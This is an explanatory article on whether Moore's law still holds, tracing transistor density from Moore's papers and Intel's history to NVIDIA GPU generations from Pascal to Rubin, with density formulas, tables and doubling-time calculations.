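# Is Moore's law still delivering? Transistor density and NVIDIA GPU generations since 2016

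## What did Moore's law say, and how fast did density double before 2016?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, an American engineer who described the trend in 1965, when he ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, and who co-founded the chip maker Intel three years later. The law describes what manufacturers have achieved and is not required by physics. Because manufacturers also used it to plan research and set targets, it was partly a forecast that they worked to make true. Engineers and executives now disagree about whether it still holds, partly because the name covers several quantities that rose together for decades and then diverged.

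A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. Manufacturers make them by the billion on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, using light to print the circuit pattern layer by layer (lithography). They then cut the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A package is the housing that joins one or more dies, often with memory, into the product a customer buys. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "28 nm" or N3P, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The number once followed the length of a part of the transistor, but it no longer matches any dimension on the chip. Transistor density is the number of transistors divided by the area of the die, in millions per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). It is an average over the whole die, which is one reason two chips from the same node can differ widely in density.

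### Moore's two papers

Moore's original argument was about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because the same piece of silicon and the same package hold more of them. But larger circuits fail more often, and beyond some size the losses from lower yield (the share of circuits that work) outweigh the savings. At any time, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

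Moore based this extrapolation on only five data points, for circuits developed between 1959 and 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's online history entry *1965*. The "components" he counted included resistors and diodes as well as transistors.

Moore's forecast did not depend on making anything smaller. He calculated that the dimensional tolerances already in use would allow a quarter of a million components per square inch, or about 390 per square millimetre, so 65,000 of them would fit in a quarter of a square inch. Manufacturers had to learn to pack components without wasting space and to make large circuits with few defects. Moore thought engineering effort would be enough to solve the problem of defects. He also wrote that it might prove more economical to build large systems out of smaller circuits, packaged separately and then connected. Several of the largest processors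 now on sale, including NVIDIA's, use a version of that idea, with more than one die in a package.

Ten years later the yearly doubling had roughly held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by cause to see whether it could continue. Between 1959 and 1975 the number of components on the most complex circuits had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger dies accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines and spaces for about 32, which together make about 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had given more of the surface to working components and less to the isolation and wiring between them.

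Cleverness was therefore the largest contribution, but it was about to run out. The 1975 point on Moore's chart was a memory chip built from charge-coupled devices, which pass packets of charge from one location to the next and need no electrical contacts inside the array. This layout had little wasted space left to remove, and Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He saw no comparable limit on die size or line width. If dies kept growing and lines kept narrowing at their old pace, those two changes alone would double the component count every 1.7 years. Moore's own estimate was slightly more cautious, with a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

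The well-known two-year figure comes from that revision. Finer lines alone had raised density 32-fold in sixteen years, a doubling every 3.2 years. The rest of the forecast growth had to come mainly from bigger dies.

### Four readings of the law

Later writers have taken at least four different claims from these papers, about the total number of transistors in one product, transistor density, cost per transistor, and computing performance. Moore started from cost per transistor in 1965, and its present state is disputed. The popular "every 18 months" comes from the claim about performance. In 1975, Intel executive David House reasoned that chip performance would double in about that time because chips would have more transistors and each transistor would be faster.

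Even Intel has described the law in more than one way. Intel's *Press Kit* describes a doubling of the number of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". In 2015 the company's chief executive told investors that Moore had predicted a doubling of transistor density. The 1965 paper does not predict this, although higher density was clearly one way to increase the number of transistors.

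The answer depends on whether Moore's law is taken to describe transistor count, density or cost. A manufacturer can double the count without raising density by making the die twice as large or putting two dies in a package. If density doubles but the price of a finished wafer does too, the cost per transistor stays the same.

Density and performance rose together for so long because of a rule known as Dennard scaling. Moore had remarked in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the conditions. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor κ (typically 1.4 per generation) and the voltage falls by the same factor, κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each switches κ times as fast. The power drawn by an area of silicon is the number of circuits on it, times the capacitance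 of each (how much charge it takes on per volt), times the clock rate, times the square of the voltage. According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), these terms change by κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ², which equals 1, so a chip could have twice as many transistors running 40% faster and produce no more heat per square millimetre. The rule broke down because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor designed to switch at a lower voltage leaks exponentially more current when it is off, and *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019) reports that this leakage became unacceptable in the early 2000s. Density kept rising while voltage stayed almost constant, and by the mid-2000s processors were dissipating up to 100 watts per square centimetre, more than the filament of a household light bulb. Beyond that it is very hard to cool a die,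 so designers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processor cores on each die instead.

*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, argues that Moore's law needed Dennard scaling because a device with ever more transistors would otherwise melt. This seems right for the decades before 2005, although engineers never followed Dennard's rules completely, as Horowitz, Alon and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. For instance, the industry kept its supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, when under the rules it should have fallen. Density kept rising after Dennard scaling failed. Rieger finds that it doubled nearly every two years, on average, from the 90 nm node of the early 2000s until 2019. Designers kept the heat in check by slowing or switching off idle parts of the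 chip.

As a result, buyers gained less from each new generation. Rieger estimates that performance per watt per dollar for a given circuit improved 7.2- to 10.3-fold every two years from 1995 to 2000, but only 2.4- to 4.7-fold every two years from 2010 to 2017. These figures are for general-purpose processors, and Rieger expects that specialised chips such as graphics processors did far better.

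### Intel's record from 1971 to 2007

To compare any of these quantities over different spans, it helps to convert growth into a doubling time:

doubling time = years × ln 2 / ln(end / start)

Here "start" and "end" are the values at the two dates, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes a constant growth rate and uses only the two end points, so the result can depend heavily on which end points are chosen. Small differences in doubling time also compound. Over a decade, a quantity grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years, 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years, and about 10-fold if it doubles every three years.

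Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first microprocessor on a single chip, had 2,250 transistors on a die of 12 mm². The company's Core 2 Duo of 2007, code-named Wolfdale and built on a 45 nm process, had 411 million on 107 mm². The count therefore grew about 183,000-fold in 36 years:

36 × 0.693 / ln(183,000) = 2.1 years

This is Moore's 1975 figure almost to the letter. Density rose from 0.00019 to 3.84 MTr/mm², a factor of about 20,500:

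36 × 0.693 / ln(20,500) = 2.5 years

The two results differ because the die became nine times larger. So the two-year rate was never purely a density rate, even when the law is supposed to have worked best.

In 1993, midway through the period, Intel's first Pentium had 3.1 million transistors on a very large die of 294 mm².

| Period | Chips compared | Die area (mm²) | Count doubled every | Density doubled every |
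|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1993 | 4004 to Pentium | 12 to 294 | 2.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 1993–2007 | Pentium to Wolfdale | 294 to 107 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 1971–2007 | 4004 to Wolfdale | 12 to 107 | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |

Intel's transistor count grew at nearly the same pace before and after 1993. Before 1993 Intel relied heavily on larger dies to increase it. After that, density grew so quickly that Intel could double the count every two years even as its dies shrank.

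Two chips are a crude sample, and much of Wolfdale's die is cache memory, which raises its density because cache packs more tightly than logic. Rieger found the same pattern in a larger set, dividing reported transistor counts by reported die areas for three decades of microprocessors. Density doubled about every three years before the mid-1990s, with larger dies accounting for the rest of the growth in transistor counts. It then doubled every 17 months between 1995 and 2000, and nearly every two years after that. The three-year figure is very close to the 3.2 years implied by Moore's 1975 estimate for finer lines alone.

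Rieger attributes the fast years to chip makers catching up with what their lithography machines could print. Until the 1990s, the repeating patterns on a chip were coarser than the machines allowed. In the mid-1990s manufacturers began to close the gap, and the pitch (the distance from one repeated feature to the next) shrank to 0.62 of its previous value every two years, where 0.8 had been normal. Because density varies with the inverse square of pitch, it grew 2.6-fold every two years instead of 1.6-fold. This extra growth ended once the patterns were as fine as the machines could print. Density growth later stayed near the two-year pace only because engineers found other ways to save area, notably the finFET, a transistor whose channel stands upright like a fin and so takes up less of the surface.

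Rieger suggests that the decade or so of Dennard scaling may have been the anomaly, and that the slower progress before and after it was normal. This is plausible for density, and it would make the late 1990s a poor standard for judging the present.

### NVIDIA's record from 1999 to 2016

NVIDIA designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and has other companies manufacture them. Its early products provide a second baseline that leads directly to the chips of the past decade.

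| Chip | Year | Process | Transistors (millions) | Die area (mm²) | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV10 | 1999 | 220 nm | 17 | 111 | 0.153 |
| NV20 | 2001 | 150 nm | 57 | 128 | 0.445 |
| NV30 | 2003 | 130 nm | 125 | 199 | 0.628 |
| G80 | 2006 | 90 nm | 681 | 480 | 1.42 |
| GT200 | 2008 | 65 nm | 1,400 | 576 | 2.43 |
| GF100 | 2010 | 40 nm | 3,200 | 526 | 6.08 |
| GK110 | 2012 | 28 nm | 7,080 | 561 | 12.6 |
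| GM200 | 2015 | 28 nm | 8,000 | 601 | 13.3 |
| GP100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 15,300 | 610 | 25.1 |

From NV10 to GP100, transistor density grew 164-fold in 17 years, doubling every 2.3 years. Transistor count grew 900-fold, doubling every 1.7 years, which is faster than Moore's law predicts. The count grew faster than density because dies also got larger, as they did at Intel before 1993. GP100's die is five and a half times the size of NV10's.

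Density grew unevenly. It more than doubled between 2008 and 2010, and doubled again by 2012. NVIDIA stayed on the 28 nm process for its next large chip, GM200, which came three years after GK110 and was only about 5% denser. Density then rose by almost 90% with the move to 16 nm in 2016.

Apple's phone processors kept getting denser during the stall, going from 9.8 MTr/mm² in 2013, at 28 nm, to 22.5 in 2014, at 20 nm. Denser manufacturing was therefore available, at least for small chips, two years before NVIDIA's large GPUs reached a similar density. The density of a company's GPUs depends on which process it chooses as well as on the best that factories can do.

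Because of the stall, the doubling time depends on the end point. Measured from NV10, density doubled every 2.0 years up to GK110 in 2012, every 2.5 years up to GM200 in 2015, and every 2.3 years up to GP100. A range of two to two and a half years is a fairer summary of NVIDIA's history than any one of these. The starting point also affects comparisons that begin in 2016. Because GP100 was a large jump in density, growth measured from it will look slower than growth measured from the chip NVIDIA was selling a year earlier.

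### Intel's 2015 statement

While NVIDIA was still on 28 nm, Intel, the company most closely identified with Moore's law, conceded that it was falling behind schedule. On 15 July 2015 Brian Krzanich, then its chief executive, told investors that "our cadence today is closer to 2.5 years than two" (Intel, *Q2 FY2015 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2015). He was referring to Intel's last two process changes, to 22 nm and to 14 nm. Intel expected the next one to take as long, so it added a third family of 14 nm products for the second half of 2016 and planned its first 10 nm product for the second half of 2017.

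Krzanich gave mainly technical reasons. Lithography was getting harder with each shrink, and the industry had never gone so long without a new generation of lithography machines. Intel did not expect machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength, to be ready for its 10 nm process, so it had to print more and more layers in several passes. Customers had also asked for a schedule they could rely on. Krzanich compared the change to Moore's 1975 revision, called such adjustments a natural part of the law's history, and said Intel would always strive to get back to two years.

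In a Fortune column, *Intel’s tweaking Moore’s Law, like Moore’s Law still matters*, Higginbotham (2015) considered the news significant for Intel's shareholders and customers but less so for the technology industry at large. She argued that phone makers cared more about power consumption than about density, and that a growing share of computing suited GPUs better than Intel's processors. Her argument concerns the performance reading of Moore's law and doesn't establish how fast density was growing.

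Krzanich's figure doesn't settle that question either, because it is the time between process nodes, which equals the doubling time only if each node doubles density. Intel's desktop processors suggest that each node less than doubled density. The quad-core Core i7 of 2008, at 45 nm, had 2.78 MTr/mm², and the quad-core Skylake of 2015, at 14 nm, had 14.3. Three changes of node in seven years had raised density 5.2-fold, or about 1.7-fold each time. The comparison is rough because the two dies hold different mixes of circuits (Skylake includes a graphics processor), but it gives a doubling time of about three years. That is slower than the cadence Krzanich announced and close to the pace Rieger found for the years before the mid-1990s.

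## How is transistor density measured, and why do the figures disagree?

Published densities for one manufacturing process can differ by more than a factor of two. For TSMC's 5 nm process and its close variants, the figures include 98 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) for NVIDIA's H100 processor, 138 for the densest logic cells and 286 for an array of memory cells. All three can be correct because they describe different pieces of silicon.

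Three measures are in common use. Average density, the measure used so far, is calculated over a whole finished die. Peak density is what a process achieves in small blocks of tightly packed logic, and no complete chip consists only of those. TSMC's "chip density" is a ratio that shows how much denser a new process would make a chip with an assumed mix of circuits. A node's name is not a measure of density, although people often read it as one.

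### How node names lost their link to size

Until the mid-1990s the node number roughly matched two real dimensions. One was gate length, the distance between the two ends of a transistor. The other was the metal half-pitch, half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Manufacturers shrank both by about 30% per generation, which halved the area of each transistor.

Gate length and half-pitch diverged when chip makers began to shrink gates faster than everything else to gain speed. The journalist Samuel Moore reports in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) that transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. By 2011, gates had become longer than the node name implied. Intel's first finFETs, at the 22 nm node, had 26 nm gates and a half-pitch of 40 nm.

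The name of TSMC's 5 nm process, N5, doesn't match the spacing of its gates, which are 51 nm apart, or of its finest wires, which are 28 nm apart. The names can also make one generation look like two, because TSMC's "4 nm" chips belong to the 5 nm family. TSMC describes N4, N4P, N4C and N4X as compatible with its 5 nm design rules, and NVIDIA's "4N" process is a customised version of N5, according to HWCooling's *Blackwell*.

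### Bohr's formula for peak density

In 2017 Mark Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, complained that some companies were advancing their node names with little or no increase in density. Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, wanted every manufacturer to publish its logic density according to one formula, which the industry had used some years before:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND2 cell / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / its area)

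Designers assemble logic from ready-made blocks called cells. A NAND2 is a very simple cell with two inputs and four transistors, while a scan flip-flop is a larger one that stores one bit. The weights reflect the ratio of very small to very large cells in typical designs.

Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, a technical blog post, supplies the dimensions for an example. Cells stand in rows of fixed height, and their width is a whole number of gate pitches (the distance from one gate to the next). Microscope images of Apple's A15 phone processor show a row height of 210 nm and a gate pitch of 51 nm for the densest N5 cells. If a NAND2 is 3 pitches wide, and a flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 pitches wide, then:

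NAND2: 4 / (3 × 51 nm × 210 nm) = 124.5 MTr/mm²

Flip-flop: 32 / (19 × 51 nm × 210 nm) = 157.3 MTr/mm²

Peak density: 0.6 × 124.5 + 0.4 × 157.3 = 137.6 MTr/mm²

The same calculation gives 90.6 for TSMC's previous process, N7, which makes N5 1.52 times as dense. Smaller dimensions account for a factor of 1.28, and the remaining 1.19 comes from the space between neighbouring cells, where N7 needs two inactive gates and N5 needs one. Bohr rejected the simpler method of multiplying gate pitch by wire pitch because it ignores differences in cell layout like this one.

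Rick Merritt (2017), in *Foundries Need Clear Benchmarks*, called the proposal "somewhat self-serving" and reported that rival manufacturers did not respond to it. Intel did have something to gain, since Bohr's formula put its 10 nm process at 100.8 MTr/mm², about 11% more than TSMC's "7 nm". But anyone with a microscope can check the result, and the formula proved more reliable than the alternative.

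TSMC said that N5 packed logic 1.7 to 1.84 times as densely as N7. Analysts applied that claim to N7's known density and got about 171 MTr/mm², a figure that circulated for years. Then Apple released the first N5 chip, the A14, with 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm². That is an average of 134 MTr/mm², close to the 137.6 from Bohr's formula. Angstronomics attributes the gap to TSMC's method, which compares layouts of a complete processor core, the Arm Cortex-A72, on the two processes. Engineers can make the same core compact or fast, so the ratio depends on which versions TSMC chooses to compare. The method does include the wiring, which Bohr's formula leaves out.

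### From a gain in logic to a gain for the chip

Even an accurate logic figure overstates what a whole chip gains, because the other circuits shrink less. For N3E, the main version of its 3 nm process, TSMC quoted about 1.6 times the logic density of N5 and 1.1 times the analog density, as WikiChip Fuse's *N3E Replaces N3; Comes In Many Flavors* (2022) reports. SRAM gained nothing: Dick James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, notes that the memory cells are no smaller than in N5. TSMC's "chip density" assumes 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog. Applied to the area of a 100 mm² die, those shares give the following result:

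| Circuits | Area on N5 (mm²) | Density gain | Area on N3E (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 50 | 1.6× | 31.3 |
| SRAM | 30 | 1.0× | 30.0 |
| Analog | 20 | 1.1× | 18.2 |
| Whole die | 100 | 1.26× | 79.4 |

A 60% gain in logic density produces a 26% gain for the whole chip. TSMC's own figure is about 30%. Taking a weighted average of the three gains, instead of adding up areas, gives 32%. Even if logic took up no space, the SRAM and analog circuits would still need 48 mm², so improving logic alone could raise this chip's density to only slightly more than double.

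The result depends on the assumed mix. With 70% logic, 20% SRAM and 10% analog, the same process would yield a gain of 1.37. According to AnandTech's *TSMC* (2024), TSMC was still using its 50/30/20 mix in 2024, when it promised 4% more density from N3P, a refinement of N3E. Such a figure is only a rough guide for a GPU with other proportions.

### Why finished chips fall below the peak

Designers can trade density for speed. In a finFET process, they can choose taller cells whose transistors have three fins instead of two and therefore carry more current. On N5 these cells are 280 nm high with a gate pitch of 57 nm, and their density by Bohr's formula is 92.3 MTr/mm², a third less than that of the dense cells. Designers can also give a cell extra gates side by side, which makes it larger but lets it drive its output harder while performing the same function.

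Wiring also limits density, because cells can be packed only as tightly as the metal layers above have room for the wires between them. The circuits around the logic that carry signals on and off the die are large and hardly shrink with each new process. There are also empty margins between logic and SRAM, because manufacturers stretch or squeeze the silicon differently in the two regions.

SRAM, by contrast, raises a chip's average density. It consists of one small cell repeated millions of times, so it packs very tightly. Samuel Moore cites a TSMC test array on the 5 nm process with the equivalent of 286 MTr/mm², twice the peak for logic. A designer can therefore raise the average just by adding cache. The A14 probably came so close to the logic peak because its SRAM made up for its less dense parts.

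For these reasons Bohr dismissed the average density of a whole chip as "not meaningful" and wanted the size of the SRAM cell reported separately. His objection is sound if the aim is to rank factories, but the average describes the whole chips that buyers get. It also needs only two published numbers, the transistor count and the chip's area, so it is the only measure available for nearly every GPU.

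### What counts as a transistor

A chip's transistor count can differ between its circuit diagram and its physical layout. In 2011 Intel gave two counts for its Sandy Bridge processor, 995 million and 1.16 billion, and *Counting Transistors* (Anand Lal Shimpi, 2011) explained why both were right. The lower number is the count in the circuit diagram. When engineers turn the diagram into a physical layout, they sometimes replace one transistor with several that work together, and the higher number is the count of transistors the factory makes. Using the higher count raises Sandy Bridge's density by 17%.

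Some discrepancies are larger and have no known explanation. Later that year AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, told reviewers that its Bulldozer processor had 1.2 billion transistors, not the 2 billion it had announced three months earlier. The die area was still 315 mm², so the calculated density fell from 6.3 to 3.8 MTr/mm². Shimpi's *AMD Revises Bulldozer Transistor Count* (2011) has no explanation for the original error.

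AMD has also published two different transistor counts for Navi 48, the GPU in its Radeon RX 9070 XT. Its product page lists 53.9 billion, which works out to 151 MTr/mm² on a die of 356.5 mm². *AMD RDNA 4 Radeon 9000 Series GPU* (Pomianowski and Pappu, 2025), presented at the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, gives 27.5 billion for the same die area, or 77 MTr/mm². The slides do not explain the difference.

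A rough calculation casts some doubt on the higher number. The slides list 74 MB of cache, which would take 3.7 billion transistors and 13 mm² at six transistors per bit and the density of TSMC's test array. The remaining 50.2 billion would average 146 MTr/mm² across the rest of the die, including the memory interfaces, which is more than the 137.6 MTr/mm² peak for N5's densest logic. The 4 nm variants may be slightly denser than N5, but a fast GPU should be well below the peak. AMD may be counting each physical gate in the layout, or something else that Bohr's formula leaves out. If it counts the way Intel did, the effect is far bigger than Sandy Bridge's 17%.

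### Chips made on similar processes

Comparing chips from one process, or from similar ones, gives some idea of how much of the density comes from the design.

| Chip | Year | Main use | Process | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA100 | 2020 | Datacenter | TSMC 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 66 |
| GA102 | 2020 | Gaming | Samsung 8 nm | 28.3 | 628 | 45 |
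| GH100 | 2022 | Datacenter | TSMC 4N | 80 | 814 | 98 |
| AD102 | 2022 | Gaming | TSMC 4N | 76.3 | 609 | 125 |
| GB202 | 2025 | Gaming | TSMC 4N | 92.2 | 750 | 123 |
| Navi 48 (AMD) | 2025 | Gaming | TSMC 4 nm | 53.9 or 27.5 | 356.5 | 151 or 77 |

The cleanest comparison is between GH100, the die in the H100, and AD102, a gaming die. NVIDIA designed both and TSMC made both on 4N in the same year, yet AD102 is 27% denser. TSMC promised about the same gain for a typical chip moving from N5 to N3E. A density difference of this size between two GPUs therefore doesn't prove that one was made on a better process.

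Level 2 cache, the large store that the whole chip shares, explains little of the density gap between GB202 and GH100. GB202 has up to 128 MB of it, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, and the hardware database TechPowerUp lists 60 MB for GH100. Removing those memory cells from both dies, again assuming the density of the test array, leaves GB202 at 118 MTr/mm² and GH100 at 96. This narrows the gap only from 25 to 22 MTr/mm². The estimate ignores registers and smaller caches, so SRAM as a whole could explain more.

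The choice of cells may explain more of it. Angstronomics points out that the H100's average density is close to the 92.3 of N5's fast three-fin cells. Similarly, GA100 averages 66, and the fast cells on TSMC's 7 nm process come to about 65 by Bohr's formula. Both datacenter chips may well rely on fast cells. But different combinations of logic, memory and interface circuits can give the same average, and NVIDIA has not published a breakdown of its dies by type of circuit.

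The 2020 pair is harder to interpret because both the factory and the design differ. TSMC's GA100 is 46% denser than GA102, but this may understate TSMC's process lead, since the datacenter design was the less dense one among the later 4N chips. If the same 27% design gap existed in 2020, the process difference would be a factor of 1.86. The published figures cannot establish whether it did, and only the same design made in both factories would isolate the effect of the process.

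Tom's Hardware's *AMD RDNA4 Navi 48 is 25% denser than Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* based its headline on AMD's launch figure but warned that companies may count transistors differently. Navi 48 is 23% denser than GB202 by AMD's higher transistor count but 37% less dense by its lower one. The chip's exact process is also uncertain, as TechPowerUp's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 Series Technical Deep Dive* names N4C while other reports name N4P. Until AMD explains its two counts, the chip is poor evidence about either design or manufacturing.

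### The Wong metric

In 2020 H.-S. Philip Wong, of Stanford University and TSMC, and colleagues proposed replacing node names with three densities, each counted per square millimetre: logic transistors (D_L), main memory cells (D_M), and connections between the two (D_C). When chips are stacked, the count includes every layer above that square millimetre. The group worried that node names that shrink towards zero made the field look finished and put off students, so they wanted numbers that rise with progress and have no natural limit.

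The proposal has an advantage for computing because moving data between processor and memory is already a major bottleneck, and denser logic doesn't relieve it. Wong and colleagues also plotted historical data in which the three densities grew in balance, in systems from phones to supercomputers. That correlation supports treating them together, though it doesn't show that future computers will need the same balance.

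A rival proposal from the same year describes only the manufacturing process. Paolo Gargini, who chairs an industry roadmap run by the engineering society IEEE, suggested stating the gate pitch, the metal pitch and the number of tiers of transistors. A 5 nm process would be labelled G48M36T1. These figures are easier to verify, but they have the weakness Bohr had identified in pitches, which is that they leave out space saved within the cell. Intel's later Intel 4 process has fast cells a third denser than N5's despite a wider metal pitch, because its engineers saved space in this way.

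The Wong metric has the opposite fault. PC Gamer's *Intel 10nm isn't bigger than AMD 7nm, you're just measuring wrong* objected that it describes a system. The result therefore changes with the memory a computer maker chooses. Samuel Moore quoted other critics who doubted that density was the right thing to measure. Intel's chief technology officer, Michael Mayberry, liked the idea of a system-level metric but said no single number could capture how good a node is. Gurtej Singh Sandhu of the memory maker Micron said that cost per bit still mattered most for memory.

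The proposal also leaves the original problem unsolved, because its originators did not specify how to measure D_L. *The Node Is Nonsense* gives a density of 260 million logic transistors per square millimetre for the best technology of the day, while Samuel Moore's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* gives 38 million for leading-edge logic on the same metric.

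## How dense is each NVIDIA GPU generation since 2016?

The density of NVIDIA's largest GPUs rose from about 25 MTr/mm² in 2016 to about 200 in 2026. This was an eightfold increase in ten years, compared with the 32-fold increase that doubling every two years would have produced. On average, density doubled about every 3.3 years, compared with every 2.3 years between 1999 and 2016. Density jumped when NVIDIA moved to a new process and usually changed little in between, so doubling times measured over shorter periods can range from under two years to about four.

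NVIDIA has two lines of large chips. The datacenter line consists of its largest computing chips, which companies now buy mainly to train and run AI models, and the consumer line consists of its largest gaming chips. Density is best tracked separately for each line, because a gaming chip can be a quarter denser than a datacenter chip made with the same process.

### The datacenter line

| Chip | Year | Process (all TSMC) | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) | Density (MTr/mm²) |
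|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 16 nm | 15.3 | 610 | 25.1 |
| GV100 (Volta) | 2017 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 25.9 |
| GA100 (Ampere) | 2020 | N7 | 54.2 | 826 | 65.6 |
| GH100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 4N | 80 | 814 | 98.3 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 4NP | 2 × 104 | 2 × 800–858 (estimate) | 121–130 (estimate) |
| Rubin | 2026 | N3P | 336 in all | 2 × 800–858 (estimate) | 196–210 (estimate) |

The names in brackets are NVIDIA's names for its chip designs, or architectures. The figures for GP100 and GV100 come from NVIDIA's Volta whitepaper, *The World's Most Advanced Data Center GPU*. Those for GA100 and GH100 come from the Hopper whitepaper (NVIDIA, 2022), which marked the GH100 specifications as preliminary. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Smith, 2024) lists the same transistor count and area for GH100. If NVIDIA rounded GH100's transistor count to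 the nearest billion, the density could be off by at most 0.6%.

### Estimates for Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell and Rubin each combine two computing dies in one package. NVIDIA has not published the area of these dies, but it describes them as limited by the reticle. The reticle limit is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 mm² on today's standard tools. At Blackwell's launch, Smith put each die at over 800 mm². HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives around 800 mm² for each Rubin die.

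Neither figure is a measurement. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to analyse them, examined a Blackwell processor for *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025), but its public summary gives no area. The summary also assigns all 208 billion transistors to a single die, which cannot be right, because even a die at the reticle limit would then have 242 MTr/mm², far above the 138 MTr/mm² of the densest logic cells on TSMC's 5 nm process. NVIDIA showed a floorplan of Rubin at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, but ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports no dimensions.

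The density can still be bounded. If each die measures between 800 and 858 mm², then:

Blackwell: 104,000 million / 858 = 121 MTr/mm², and 104,000 million / 800 = 130 MTr/mm²

Rubin: 168,000 million / 858 = 196 MTr/mm², and 168,000 million / 800 = 210 MTr/mm²

The true values probably lie near the middle of these ranges. NVIDIA's last three single-die datacenter chips measured 814 to 826 mm², and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* described GV100, at 815 mm², as the largest GPU TSMC could build. With dies of that size, Blackwell would have a density of 126 to 128 MTr/mm² and Rubin 203 to 206.

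Rubin's figure is also uncertain because its transistor count may include the package's smaller input/output dies as well as its two computing dies, which would make the computing dies' true density lower. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes one smaller die that handles the connection to the central processor and a larger one that handles the links to other GPUs. In its comparison with Blackwell, NVIDIA gives 336 billion transistors as the count for the ["full chip"], but doesn't say whether that includes the input/output dies. If it does, the computing dies have fewer than 168 billion each. If the smaller dies held a tenth of the total, for example, the computing dies would have about 151 billion transistors each and a density of 176 to 189 MTr/mm².

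The higher range may overstate how much the manufacturing process improved. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell on computing dies of about the same size, but TSMC's figures for a typical chip imply that N3P has only about 1.35 times the density of N5 (30% more from N5 to N3E and another 4% to N3P). Counting the input/output dies would explain part of the difference. So would moving those loosely packed circuits off the main dies, which raises the average density even if the process stays the same. NVIDIA may also have used more cache or denser cells. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

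### The consumer line

| Chip | Year | Process | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP102 (Pascal) | 2016 | TSMC 16 nm | 11.8 | 471 | 25.1 |
| TU102 (Turing) | 2018 | TSMC 12 nm | 18.6 | 754 | 24.7 |
| GA102 (Ampere) | 2020 | Samsung 8 nm | 28.3 | 628 | 45.1 |
| AD102 (Ada Lovelace) | 2022 | TSMC 4N | 76.3 | 609 | 125.3 |
| GB202 (Blackwell) | 2025 | TSMC 4N | 92.2 | 750 | 122.9 |

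NVIDIA's article on the Turing architecture gives the figures for TU102 and compares it with GP102. It rounds GP102's transistor count to 12 billion, which would make the density 25.5 million transistors per mm². The table uses the more precise 11.8 billion from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GP102*. Chips and Cheese reports the same count and area for GB202 as the table.

All of these dies have published areas, so the consumer densities don't rely on estimates. Smaller consumer dies made on the same processes have similar densities, so the largest chips are not outliers. NVIDIA's five Turing dies range from 23 to 25 MTr/mm², and its gaming dies on Samsung's 8 nm process range from 43 to 45. The Ada Lovelace dies with published transistor counts range from 121 to 125, and the gaming Blackwell dies range from 113 to 123.

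The last two ranges overlap because NVIDIA stayed on 4N. HWCooling compares the second-largest die of each generation. GB203 has 45.6 billion transistors on 378 mm², and its predecessor AD103 had 45.9 billion on 378.6 mm², so both have about 121 MTr/mm². According to Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory*, GB202 has 21% more transistors than AD102 but a 24% larger die, which makes it slightly less dense.

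### Doubling times since 2016

GH100 is the most recent datacenter chip with a published die area. From GP100 to GH100, density grew by a factor of 98.3 / 25.1 = 3.9 in six years:

6 × 0.693 / ln(3.9) = 3.0 years

A two-year doubling time would have required an eightfold increase, to about 201 MTr/mm². Extending the comparison to Rubin gives a factor of 7.8 to 8.4 in ten years. Taking 8 as a round figure:

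10 × 0.693 / ln(8) = 3.3 years

The uncertainty about Rubin's die makes little difference to the doubling time. The full range of die areas gives 3.3 to 3.4 years, or 3.4 to 3.6 if a tenth of the transistors are on the input/output dies. If density had doubled every two years, it would have reached roughly Rubin's level in 2022 and about 803 MTr/mm² in 2026.

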